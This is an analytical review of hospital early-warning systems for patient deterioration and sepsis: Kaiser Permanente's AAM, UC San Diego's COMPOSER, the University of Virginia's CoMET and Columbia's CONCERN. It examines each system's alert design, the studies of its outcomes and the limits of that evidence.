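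The programme needs an RRT nurse with no assigned patients on duty at all times. AHRQ puts the requirement at 4.2 full-time posts per hospital, which is just enough to cover every hour if each nurse works 40 hours a week and takes no leave. Across 21 hospitals that makes 88 posts, or more than 11 hours of RRT cover for every alert. These nurses also answer other emergency calls and visit high-risk patients. Hospitals that previously had less RRT cover gained an experienced nurse as well as a score. Kaiser Permanente's *Nursing Annual 2017* (2018) describes the remote nurses as critical care nurses with at least a master's degree.

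### The 2020 study of deaths

Escobar and colleagues studied 19 hospitals from August 2015 to February 2019. They left the two pilot hospitals out of the main analysis because those had followed a different protocol. The programme started at the first of the 19 in August 2016 and at the last in January 2019. The three hospitals expected to have the most deaths and other outcomes went first, in random order. The other 16 followed in an order based on practical and geographic considerations.

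To find comparable patients, the researchers calculated the score from old records and noted when each patient would have set off an alert. Patients who reached the alert threshold before their hospital started the programme formed the comparison group. Of 548,838 hospital stays, 43,949 reached the threshold, 15,487 with the programme running and 28,462 without it.

| Patients who reached the threshold | With AAM | Without AAM | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
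|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | relative risk 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| Admitted to the ICU | 17.7% | 20.9% | relative risk 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) |
| Mean hospital stay, survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days | discharge rate ratio 1.07 (1.03 to 1.11) |
| Alive, out of hospital and not readmitted at 30 days | 66.3% | 62.5% | relative risk 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06) |

A discharge rate ratio above 1 means patients left hospital sooner. The analysis adjusted for age, severity of illness, chronic conditions, diagnosis, lasting differences between hospitals and the general trend over time.

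Mortality within 30 days, which includes deaths after discharge, fell by as many percentage points as mortality in the hospital did. So even if better palliative care moved some deaths from the hospital to a hospice, that can't explain the main result. The extra attention to flagged patients didn't noticeably harm those who stayed below the threshold, whose relative risk of death was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02).

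The study estimates that the programme reduced mortality after an alert by 3.8 percentage points, equivalent to 520 deaths a year (95% confidence interval 209 to 831). The 520 makes sense only as a projection for a year with every hospital taking part, because only 15,487 stays came under the programme, and 3.8% of those is about 590 deaths across the whole study. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *National recognition for Kaiser Permanente early alert system* instead treats 520 as the number of deaths prevented in each year of the study, which would total about 1,800. AHRQ's profile mistakenly describes the two pilot hospitals as the intervention group.

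### Model, nurses and protocol together

The staggered start makes this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after study. If deaths had been falling across the whole region, they would also have fallen at hospitals still waiting for the programme. The method can't rule out the effects of other changes that reached each hospital along with the programme: RRT staffing, staff training, rescue protocols, palliative care and new documentation. The first three hospitals also supplied nearly half of the stays under the programme, so the result depends heavily on them, although the researchers found limited variation between hospitals.

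Escobar and colleagues could not determine from the records how the programme might have saved lives. They found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign checks, treatments or changes to care directives. Patients in the programme were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but this benefit is separate from preventing deaths. The researchers accept that a broad change in hospital culture could account for the fall in deaths. They also cite a smaller randomised trial by Marin Kollef and colleagues, in which deterioration alerts shortened hospital stays but did not change ICU admissions or deaths.

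The study can't show whether hiding the score was a good idea, because no group of hospitals used the same nurses and protocols while displaying the score. It didn't measure alert fatigue either. The most useful follow-up would randomise wards within the programme to show or hide the score and keep everything else the same.

### Evidence since 2020

In a March 2026 policy brief, Kaiser Permanente reports that AAM still runs in 21 hospitals and saves about 500 lives a year. That figure matches the projection from data that ended in 2019, and Kaiser appears to have published no newer comparison of deaths. Kaiser Permanente's *A model of excellence* reports that the Antioch hospital topped the programme's internal ranking for six consecutive years. Such a ranking can show that managers still pay attention to the programme, but not that the original benefit has persisted.

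There also seems to be no published analysis of AAM's cost or of its effects on different patient groups. Researchers have tried to analyse group effects for another hospital's deterioration model. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model*, which summarises work by Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025), reports a notable improvement in the documentation of care goals for an underserved group.

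The closest thing to a replication comes from 11 hospitals in New Jersey, which use a different score, the Epic Deterioration Index. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system launched, and that the adjusted odds of death fell by 18%, about the size of Kaiser's effect. Staff can see the score in the health record, and Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes green, yellow and red bands. The alert goes straight to the rapid response team (RRT), with no remote nurse in between. RRT activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, so care visibly changed here. The fall in deaths could still have other causes, and the hospitals credit the whole program, including staff education.

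At another academic hospital, nurses and physicians responded together to alerts from the same index. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) links the alerts to a drop of 10.4 percentage points in a combined measure of rapid response team calls, ICU transfers and cardiac arrests. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, because the two groups should be nearly identical apart from the alert.

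*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) describes a bias that arises in this method when researchers classify patients by their highest score. For example, two patients might both set off an alert at 61 when the threshold is 60. One responds to treatment and never scores higher, while the other gets worse and reaches 75. Only the first is then counted as "just above" the threshold, which makes the alert look more effective than it was. The paper doesn't reassess any published result, so the size of the bias in practice is unknown.

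Duke has started its own 12-hour deterioration score, which pages a response team nurse directly. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the main hospital had sent 3,966 notifications for 1,437 stays by mid-April 2026. That is nearly three per stay, the same rate as in Kaiser's pilot, even though each page blocks further pages for hours. Duke now plans to add clinical details to the page to help the nurse understand why the patient may be getting worse.

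### Hiding the score or sharing it

Bedside nurses know things that aren't in the chart. Under Kaiser's system, a patient with a 6% risk triggers no call, and a nurse who thinks the patient "looks wrong" can't see that the score has doubled since morning. In the pilot, either the nurse's concern or the rising score might have prompted an early visit. Nurses can also trace an implausible score to a mistyped blood pressure, but only if they can see the score and its inputs.

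A visible score may reassure people when it shouldn't, because AAM misses about half of all deteriorations. A nurse who reads "2%" beside the name of a patient who seems unwell may wait before calling for help. Hiding the score prevents this, but it creates a milder version of the same danger if ward staff come to assume that a patient is stable because no one has phoned.

Nurses' unions have pressed for openness. KQED's *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024) covers a protest by about 200 nurses outside Kaiser's San Francisco hospital. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a union president, said that AAM produced inaccurate alarms and missed some patients who were getting worse quickly. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and that they don't replace human assessment. Both complaints are consistent with the published accuracy figures, which suggest that the system could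 be useful but that staff can't rely on it alone.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who takes instructions from a virtual nurse whose name and location she never learns. Kaiser's procedure partly avoids this problem because the remote nurse calls an RRT nurse who works in the same hospital as the bedside staff. The call does less to address Wells and Park's other complaint, that nobody tells nurses who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

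Much of what the unions want concerns testing, accuracy and a say in how hospitals introduce these tools. Kaiser could publish each hospital's missed cases and false alarms, and involve ward nurses in setting the threshold, without putting a live score on any screen. It could also keep sending alerts to the remote nurses but let bedside staff open the score, its inputs and its recent trend when they are worried about a patient. That would bring back some of the pilot's early interventions without adding another alarm. Some hospitals display scores openly on their wards, and the New Jersey results suggest that deaths can fall while scores are visible. Both Kaiser and New Jersey send alerts to a response team that can see the patient in person.

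## COMPOSER at UC San Diego: an alert that asks the nurse for a response

In the two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego (UCSD), sepsis warnings go to the patient's own nurse. The warning pops up in the health record, and the nurse chooses an answer from a short list. A model called COMPOSER calculates the score. Its developers include Supreeth Shashikumar and Shamim Nemati, who earlier worked on DeepAISE, the score on Emory's patient cards.

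At Emory, a remote nurse worked down a ranked list of about 100 patients. An emergency nurse has only a few patients and opens their charts throughout the shift, so ranking them would add little. A remote colleague would also have less time to review the chart and call. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, tested COMPOSER on UCSD records. In intensive care, the first alarm came a median of 12.2 hours before clinicians ordered antibiotics, compared with 2.1 hours in the emergency department.

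### The alert and its three answers

Every hour, the software estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the risk is above the threshold, an alert appears when the nurse opens the patient's chart. It warns of severe sepsis and lists the model's main reasons. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes the nurse's choices and how long each one blocks further alerts:

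| Answer | Next alert blocked for |
|---|---|
| No infection suspected | 8 hours |
| Sepsis treatment/workup in progress | 12 hours |
| Will notify MD immediately | 12 hours |

A nurse who chooses to notify the physician can send a secure message from inside the alert, which Emory's screen did not allow. But the 12-hour block starts when the nurse chooses the answer, whether or not the physician replies. The alert also has no answer for a nurse who is unsure and wants to recheck the patient in an hour.

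The alert doesn't appear if staff have already started the sepsis bundle or moved the patient to comfort care. The team also left out obvious cases. In Brooks's article *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, the emergency physician Gabriel Wardi explains that nobody needs a model to spot sepsis in a patient who arrives with a fever, a fast heart rate and low blood pressure.

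The developers chose nurses largely because the alert appears only when the patient's chart is open. Nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and not open a particular chart for some time. Physicians see only a passive display, a small blue cross in the record. The UCSD nurse has seen the patient, unlike the nurses who phone physicians at Duke, and can report more than is in the chart.

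Before launch, the team surveyed nurses about their needs and revised the alert based on their comments. Physicians also reviewed the model's output during a silent trial, in which staff caring for the patients saw no alerts. The published account doesn't list the changes nurses asked for, so their influence on the final design is as hard to trace as it was at Emory.

### When the model withholds a score

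COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a score when a patient's data look too unlike the data used to develop it. It checks this with conformal prediction, a statistical method for judging whether a new case fits with earlier ones.

The network first condenses the patient's data into a vector, H, which is a list of numbers. The software compares it with two reference sets of earlier vectors, one from patients approaching sepsis and one from patients who weren't. For each set, it calculates how unusual the new vector is:

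η = −Σ (H · Hⱼ) / (|H| |Hⱼ|)

Each term in the sum measures how closely H points in the same direction as one reference vector Hⱼ. The minus sign makes η higher for a patient who resembles few of the others. The software then works out what share of the M reference examples are at least as unusual:

p = (number of examples with η at least as high as the patient's) / M

If p is 0.05 or less for both sets, the software withholds the score. Suppose each set has 1,000 examples, and only 30 sepsis examples and 12 non-sepsis examples are at least as unusual as the patient. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.012, so the patient gets no score. If 80 sepsis examples were at least as unusual, the first p-value would be 0.08 and the software would calculate a score.

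In the emergency departments that Shashikumar and colleagues studied, the check withheld 14% to 16% of hourly scores for patients without sepsis and 7% to 10% for those approaching sepsis. In the ICUs, it withheld 25% to 28% and 12% to 14%, respectively. In a typical group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every score withheld during the relevant hours.

On the UCSD nurse's screen, an indeterminate result, which has no score, looks the same as a low risk because neither produces an alert. The developers acknowledge that it isn't obvious how users should treat the two differently. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that missing data could lead to a request for more tests. Sisson reports in *Research looks at AI for early detection of sepsis* (2024) that Nemati described a message that would ask the nurse for fresh vital signs when the model's uncertainty was high. This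 would give the nurse something to do but would also add alerts.

If a quarter of hourly scores were indeterminate, a ranked list like Emory's would have no score for about 25 of 100 patients at any given time. The screen could put these patients in a separate group labeled with the reason, such as "no recent laboratory results".

COMPOSER also reduces the influence of old measurements, a problem that the Emory team had noticed but not solved. It multiplies each scaled value by a weight:

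weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a number fitted separately for each input. A new result has a weight of 1, which falls to 0.54 after a day if α is 1. Because 0 is the average value on this scale, an abnormal result moves towards normal as it ages. A score could therefore fall because nobody has repeated a test, which is another reason to show the time of each result.

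The developers credit the indeterminate category with a large reduction in false alarms. On Emory's ICU records, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, 85.5% fewer than a simpler neural network. That is about four an hour for 100 patients, compared with about 22 in the worked example for DeepAISE. The comparison with DeepAISE favors COMPOSER, because its developers counted an alarm as correct up to 48 hours before sepsis instead of six. The large reduction relative to the simpler network is hard to reconcile with the two models' reported PPVs, which were nearly equal at 24.3% and 23.0%.

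### How nurses responded

The alert went live on December 7, 2022. Over the next five months, it appeared an average of 235 times a month, or about eight times a day across both departments. Each nurse saw 1.65 alerts a month on average. Nurses left the chart without responding to the alert in only 5.9% of cases, and in about 55% they chose "Will notify MD immediately". The pattern stayed much the same throughout.

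This is a far better response than Duke's earlier pop-ups received, and the low number of alerts probably helped. But an answer shows only what the nurse intended to do. The study doesn't report how many nurses then contacted a physician, or how often each answer was right. Without knowing how many patients in the "no infection suspected" group developed sepsis, we can't tell whether the nurses were filtering the alerts well or the eight-hour block was dangerous.

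Nurses also had little chance to learn from experience. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues later measured COMPOSER's PPV at 25% on live data from the same departments (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, 2025). At that rate, a nurse would receive a correct alert about once every two and a half months, which is much less practice than Kaiser's remote nurses get.

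### The estimated fall in deaths

The outcome study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the launch with 1,152 after it. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the monthly results before launch, accounting for season, patient numbers, age, severity of illness and COVID-19, and used it to predict what would have happened without the alert.

| Measure | Before launch | Predicted without alert | Observed with alert |
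|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Received enough fluid on time, if in shock or with low blood pressure | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Transferred to the ICU | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The differences between predicted and observed outcomes were all statistically significant except for ICU transfers. The estimated reduction in mortality was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), equivalent to 22 lives over the five months. Organ failure scores also worsened slightly less in the three days after sepsis began.

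The estimated reduction in deaths depends heavily on the prediction. The death rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points from its level before launch, and the other 1.1 points come from a rise that the model predicted but that didn't happen. A simple comparison of the periods before and after launch is compatible with anything from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 1.1. The improvement in bundle compliance doesn't depend much on the prediction, because compliance before launch was almost the same as the predicted figure.

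There was reason to expect a rise because the alert's first five months were mostly in winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But the researchers had only 23 months of earlier data, which covered each calendar month at most twice, and both years included the pandemic. Patients after launch were also about as ill as those before, with the same median organ failure score and lactate level.

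Another reason for caution is that the death rate fell while the number of deaths hardly changed. From the study's figures, the departments saw about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. The number of these patients who later died in hospital was about 0.74 for each day before the launch and 0.75 for each day after it. The rate fell because more patients were counted as having sepsis.

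Winter infections could explain the extra patients, in which case the alert may still have saved lives. However, the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered blood cultures and given at least four days of antibiotics. An alert that prompted more testing and treatment could add milder cases to the count and lower the death rate without saving anyone. The similar median severity makes a large influx of mild cases less likely, but a small influx might barely change the median.

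The alert would also have needed a very large effect on the patients it reached. It appeared about 1,120 times in the five months. If a quarter of those alerts were correct, they reached at most 280 patients with sepsis, about 32 of whom would have died at the predicted rate. Saving 22 lives would have meant preventing two-thirds of those deaths. The alert may have been more accurate in use, or may have made staff more watchful with other patients, as the researchers suggest. But the rise in timely antibiotics amounts to only about 21 patients, even if the measure covered everyone in the group.

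Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, which Sisson identifies as the one in Hillcrest, and not at the one in La Jolla. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes the Hillcrest site as a "safety net" hospital. The difference between the sites could be due to chance, so this doesn't prove that the alert worked better in Hillcrest. Bundle compliance rose at both hospitals, however, so better compliance did not reliably lead to fewer deaths, a weakness already known from research on SEP-1.

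The researchers did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, who would make up about three-quarters of those flagged at a PPV of 25%. Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action* that emergency departments should judge sepsis alerts partly by whether they increase overtreatment. UCSD's baseline rate of overtreatment was high. In *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025) used COMPOSER and a second model to sort patients with suspected sepsis into risk groups. In the lowest-risk group at UCSD, 76% received antibiotics, but only 15% met the definition of sepsis.

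### Antibiotics after "will notify"

The outcome study offers faster antibiotics as a plausible reason for the fall in deaths. The researchers compared the time from arrival to the first antibiotic for each answer, after adjusting for age, sex, illness and how busy the department was. The table compares each group with patients whose nurse gave no answer:

| Nurse's answer | Antibiotics earlier by (95% confidence interval) |
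|---|---|
| No infection suspected | 13.2 hours (0.1 later to 26.6 earlier) |
| Sepsis treatment/workup in progress | 19.2 hours (4.6 to 33.7) |
| Will notify MD immediately | 20.0 hours (7.5 to 32.4) |

Patients whose nurse promised to notify the physician received antibiotics only 0.8 hours sooner than patients whose treatment or tests were already under way. In the second group, the team had begun work before the nurse answered, so a message to the physician can't explain the early antibiotics. Nurses' answers probably depend partly on how infected the patient looks, and physicians treat obvious infections sooner with or without a message. Gross and colleagues found a similar pattern at UCSD, where the median time to antibiotics was 1.7 hours in the highest-risk group and 4.6 hours in the lowest.

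A useful alert could also produce this result. Perhaps nobody had recognised sepsis in the "will notify" patients, and the nurse's message helped them catch up with those already receiving care. UCSD could test this by randomly hiding some alerts and comparing treatment times for all patients above the threshold, whatever the nurse answered.

### Later versions and a randomised trial

Sisson reports that by 2024 UCSD was extending COMPOSER to hospital inpatients and planning to install it at a newly acquired hospital. No randomised trial of the alert appears to have been published. Gross and colleagues applied the model at a second health system, UC Irvine, but studied antibiotic timing in patient records and did not test whether showing the score changed care.

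One version of COMPOSER adds a large language model to reduce false alarms. When COMPOSER's score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs such as fever, confusion or a history of fluid loss. A separate calculation ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and pancreatitis. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert regardless of the notes.

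Shashikumar and colleagues ran this version silently on 754 emergency patients in May and June 2024. Its PPV was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both had a sensitivity of 70.8%. But the researchers counted an alert as false only if severe sepsis ranked first for a patient who didn't have it. A nurse would also have seen alerts for patients in whom it ranked second to fifth, so the PPV in practice would probably be lower. Relying on notes could also repeat a problem from Duke, because the alert may give the team no new information if a physician has already written that an infection is likely.

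UCSD has completed a randomised trial that used language models differently, to give physicians feedback after they treated sepsis. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians to two groups. One group received an email about each sepsis case soon after the patient's discharge. The other received feedback only on the few cases chosen for official reporting, usually three to four months later.

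Compliance with SEP-1 was 82.9% in the email group and 70.1% in the other group, but deaths and ICU admissions did not differ significantly. The trial by Boussina and colleagues included only 301 patients, too few to detect a realistic difference in deaths. Most of the improvement came from the fluid requirement, which physicians can meet by giving the full amount or recording a valid reason for giving less, so some of the gain may reflect better notes and no change in treatment. One physician who rated the trial for McMaster University's KT+ service noted that participants knew which group they were in and that the groups were unequal in size (180 and 121 patients).

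The developers now have a financial interest in related products. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026), the hospital's announcement of the trial, discloses that Nemati and two other authors hold equity in Clairyon, a digital health start-up they co-founded, and that an award to the company partly funded the work. All three also worked on the COMPOSER outcome study, so an independent test of the alert would be especially valuable.

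## CoMET and CONCERN: trials of scores displayed on hospital wards

The sepsis alert at UC San Diego prompts the nurse for a response, whereas two other systems are passive displays. CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories), from the University of Virginia, computes risk largely from heart-monitor data. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), from Columbia University and its partners, estimates how worried nurses are from when and how often they make entries in the health record.

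CoMET and CONCERN have each been tested in a published randomised trial with patient outcomes, unlike the scores at Emory, Duke, Kaiser and UCSD. The CoMET trial found no benefit. In the CONCERN trial, the risk of dying in hospital was about a third lower on units that displayed the score.

### Reading the comet

The CoMET screen shows each patient as a comet on a graph. Spaeder, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe its use in a children's ICU in *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*. There, a comet further to the right means a higher risk of unstable circulation, and one further up means a higher risk of respiratory failure. The head contains the bed number and is large and bright red when the patient is at high risk. The tail traces the patient's position over the previous three hours, so a long tail means the patient's risk has recently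 changed.

Both scores give a patient's risk over the next 12 hours as a multiple of the unit's average, so a score of 4 means four times the average risk. This makes patients easy to compare, but a nurse can't tell the actual chance of an event from the score alone. If the average patient had a 1% chance, a score of 4 would mean a 4% chance, and 24 out of 25 such patients would have no event.

Next to the graph is a list that ranks patients by a combined score:

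combined score = √(circulation score² + respiratory score²)

A child with scores of 3 and 4 has a combined score of 5, and a child with scores of 4.9 and 1 has almost the same combined score. The list places them together, but the graph separates the child with two problems from the child with one. Selecting a bed shows the scores for the past 24, 48 or 72 hours.

*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the data used by the version of CoMET for adult wards. The software reads the heart's electrical trace at 200 samples a second and extracts the time between beats and the breathing rate. From these it calculates how variable and irregular the rhythms are. It adds laboratory results and the vital signs that nurses enter, and updates the score every 15 minutes. The developers had found subtle changes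 in these rhythms up to 24 hours before patients visibly deteriorated.

None of these sources predicts deterioration well on its own. *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration*, a study the ward models are based on, reported AUCs of 0.69 for routine vital signs, 0.65 for the heart trace and 0.63 for laboratory results. The heart trace is therefore useful only for what it adds to the other two, and it was available before only 395 of the study's 755 deteriorations.

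### Training and an optional response

Before the trial, the Virginia team held more than 50 education sessions, which reached over 120 clinicians, and recruited 12 nurses and physicians to support colleagues on the wards. Rapid response nurses and other staff commented on the draft guidelines for responding to a score. During the trial, research coordinators were to join ward rounds, bring up the display and discuss the trends. Nurses were to look at the score whenever they took vital signs, and the software copied it into the health record every hour.

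The guidelines suggested that if a score rose by 2 or more within three hours, the nurse should assess the patient and consider telling the nurse practitioner or resident physician. The team expected two or three such rises per ward per day, or about one for each nurse every three shifts. Because the score is a multiple of the average risk, a rise of 2 always adds the same number of percentage points to a patient's risk, but it triples the risk if the score started at 1 and increases it by 40% if the score started at 5.

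Staff did not have to respond to the score in any set way. A nurse might take a blood culture, start oxygen, call the rapid response team or check again in an hour. In the team's earlier work in intensive care, clinicians had said they preferred an open protocol that relied on their expertise. This freedom suits a score that predicts several kinds of deterioration, but it means the display gives staff little guidance on what to do. A nurse who sees a comet drift upwards still has to work out whether the cause is fluid in the lungs, pneumonia or something else.

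### A trial that randomised beds

The trial took place on a cardiology and cardiac surgery floor with 85 beds in 56 rooms. The researchers divided the rooms into 14 groups of about six beds each. Every two months, they randomly selected which groups would have comets on the screen. Randomisation began in January 2021 and was planned to continue for 20 months.

The main outcome was the number of hours, out of the first 21 days, that a patient spent free of serious deterioration. Serious deterioration meant death, cardiac arrest, or an emergency ICU transfer, intubation or operation. Patients who went home well counted as having all 504 hours, those who died counted as having none, and a patient who went to the ICU in an emergency in hour 26 counted as having 25.

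*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 10,422 hospital visits. The display made no difference to the main outcome. Among patients who deteriorated, those in beds with the display had more event-free hours before deteriorating, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the display could have changed which patients deteriorated.

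The score identified sicker patients. Those with a large spike stayed an average of 6.8 days, compared with 3.4 days for other patients. AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition* also reports that the model remained accurate in the trial's patients, especially for respiratory problems, although its developers had built it five years before the pandemic. Poor prediction is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of benefit.

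Keim-Malpass and colleagues point to patients who changed beds. Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and the analysis excluded those patients from the time of the move. The protocol had allowed for losing 11% of patients through bed moves and new random draws, but the moves were still a problem because sicker patients tended to move into beds with the display.

Suppose a patient in a bed without the comet display starts breathing faster on the third day. Staff move the patient to a bed with the display, and the patient goes to the ICU on the fourth day. The analysis records three days without an event for the group without the display and doesn't count the ICU transfer as an event in either group. Enough cases like this would make the group without the display look healthier than it was and could hide a real benefit of the display. Staff may also have moved these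 patients because they found the display useful for patients they were worried about, though the published abstract doesn't give their reasons.

A second weakness of the comparison was that one nurse could look after patients with and without the comet display on the same shift, and beds might switch groups after two months. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, lists "standard CoMET device training" for the group without the display. If the training taught nurses to watch for slow changes in breathing, they would presumably have done so for all their patients. The trial therefore measured what the display added for already trained staff, rather than whether the whole programme helped.

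### CoMET in a children's ICU

The University of Virginia also installed CoMET in its 24-bed children's ICU, with large screens at the main work stations and a web version on every computer. Under the stricter protocol there, staff must alert a physician or advanced practice provider if a score rises by 2 within three hours or exceeds 4, and that clinician must then evaluate the child.

Spaeder and colleagues compared the 18 months before the display with the 18 months after it. Cardiac arrests fell from 3.0 to 2.4 per 1,000 patient-days, a difference that could be due to chance. Arrests in which the child's circulation did not return fell more clearly, from 1.4 to 0.4 per 1,000 patient-days, or from about 12 arrests to four. However, the share of children who died in the ICU after an arrest did not change, so it isn't clear that the display saved lives.

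The study had no control group, and the researchers couldn't measure how often staff followed the protocol. At least one score exceeded 4 about 21 times a day, nearly once per bed, so the protocol required many evaluations. Nihon Kohden, which makes the software, gives the university free access to it.

Better evidence for a passive display comes from newborns. In an earlier randomised trial of more than 3,000 very low birth weight infants, mortality was 20% lower in the group whose heart-rate scores were displayed. The CoMET protocol cites this trial as a reason for testing the idea in adults. The score was developed to detect sepsis in premature babies, so a rise suggests a fairly short list of next steps. Adult heart patients deteriorate for many more reasons, which may be why the result didn't carry over.

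### Worry as a source of data

CONCERN, by contrast, starts from the observation that a nurse who thinks a patient looks wrong will often check on that patient more frequently, write a comment beside a reading or take a blood pressure in the middle of the night. As CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* puts it, worried nurses "change how they measure the patient." The health record stores these extra readings and comments, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that staff rarely view the comments, and that the electronic record has no equivalent of the coloured paper nurses used to put at the front of a chart.

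There is good evidence that nurses' worry predicts deterioration. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four Mayo Clinic units to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, the average risk of an ICU transfer was 0.15% a day. The risk was 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a 4. Independent reviewers agreed with the nurses in 77% of 492 suspected deteriorations.

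The accuracy may be slightly inflated, because a worried nurse's call for help can itself lead to a transfer. When a nurse's worry rose to 4, the nurse called a physician or other prescriber in 98% of cases, but that person came to the bedside in only 43%.

CONCERN doesn't ask nurses for a rating. Every hour, it looks back over 12 hours of their records, as Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describe. The model uses:

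- how often nurses record vital signs and add comments to them
- drugs given "as needed" and drugs withheld
- how often nurses write notes, and what the notes contain
- the times at which all this happens

The model does not use the vital-sign readings themselves. A heart rate of 60 and one of 140 count the same if a nurse recorded them at the same times and added no comment. Even so, in earlier tests the model was about as accurate as the Modified Early Warning Score, which relies on the readings, and it identified deterioration 42 hours sooner.

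The result appears as a coloured circle. Red means the patient already shows signs of deterioration, yellow means increased risk, and green means low risk. New patients are grey until they have 12 hours of records. The developers set the thresholds to limit how many patients are flagged, with 2% to 3% of patients in red. Their protocol gives the yellow share as 20% to 25% in one place and 10% in another. On a 30-bed ward, that means three to seven yellow patients and usually no more than one red. A limit of this kind keeps the workload steady, but when more patients than usual are at risk, it could leave someone green who would normally be yellow.

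Rossetti and colleagues expected the most benefit for yellow patients, since staff usually know about the red ones already.

### How nurses and physicians shaped CONCERN

In design sessions, nurses and physicians told the developers which features of existing tools they found useful. Focus groups then reviewed mock-ups of the screen and early results from the model. Finally, clinicians tried a working prototype. According to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, 17 nurses took part in six simulation sessions.

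At least two decisions can be traced to these focus groups, more than can be traced this way in the published accounts of the Emory and UCSD screens. The participants didn't want interruptive alarms, so the developers put the circle in a column of the patient list that clinicians already used. An asterisk marks a colour that has changed within the past hour. The developers chose logistic regression partly because the participants wanted to understand the model and partly because of the hospital's computer systems.

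Double-clicking the circle opens a page with the factors behind the colour and its trend over 72 hours. Clicking a factor brings up the relevant chart entries, whereas Emory's nurses had to look these up themselves.

Nurse and physician leaders also helped plan the training, which took about 30 minutes. Posters, pocket cards and specially trained colleagues on each unit supported it.

In separate interviews, 17 clinicians said they trusted a prediction more when it agreed with their own impression. This is a problem for most risk scores, because a prediction that always agrees with its user is of little use. It matters less for CONCERN, because the colour reflects the bedside nurse's own behaviour. That nurse will often find it unsurprising, but a physician who covers several wards, or a remote nurse in a tele-ICU, may be learning of the bedside nurse's worry for the first time.

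### The CONCERN trial

The trial randomised whole units instead of beds. On units without the display, the model ran without showing staff its scores. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* gives the final size as 74 units in two health systems, with 60,893 hospital encounters, about half of them on units with CONCERN. The units were in four hospitals and included ordinary wards and ICUs.

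The table combines Columbia's percentages with confidence intervals from a summary by Peter Liu:

| Outcome | Change with CONCERN | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death in hospital | 35.6% lower | 0.53 to 0.78 |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5% lower | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Risk of unplanned ICU transfer | 24.9% higher | 1.09 to 1.43 |

Hospital stays were 11.2% shorter, or more than half a day, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. (Liu's ratio for length of stay implies about 9%.)

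CONCERN's estimated effect on deaths is remarkably large. The researchers planned the trial assuming about 37.5 deaths per 10,000 patient-days. A 35.6% reduction would bring that down to about 24, or about 15 fewer deaths a year on a full 30-bed unit. Kaiser's programme, which had remote nurses and rescue protocols, was associated with a 16% reduction, and only among patients who reached the alert threshold. CONCERN's estimate covers all patients on the unit, most of whom had green circles.

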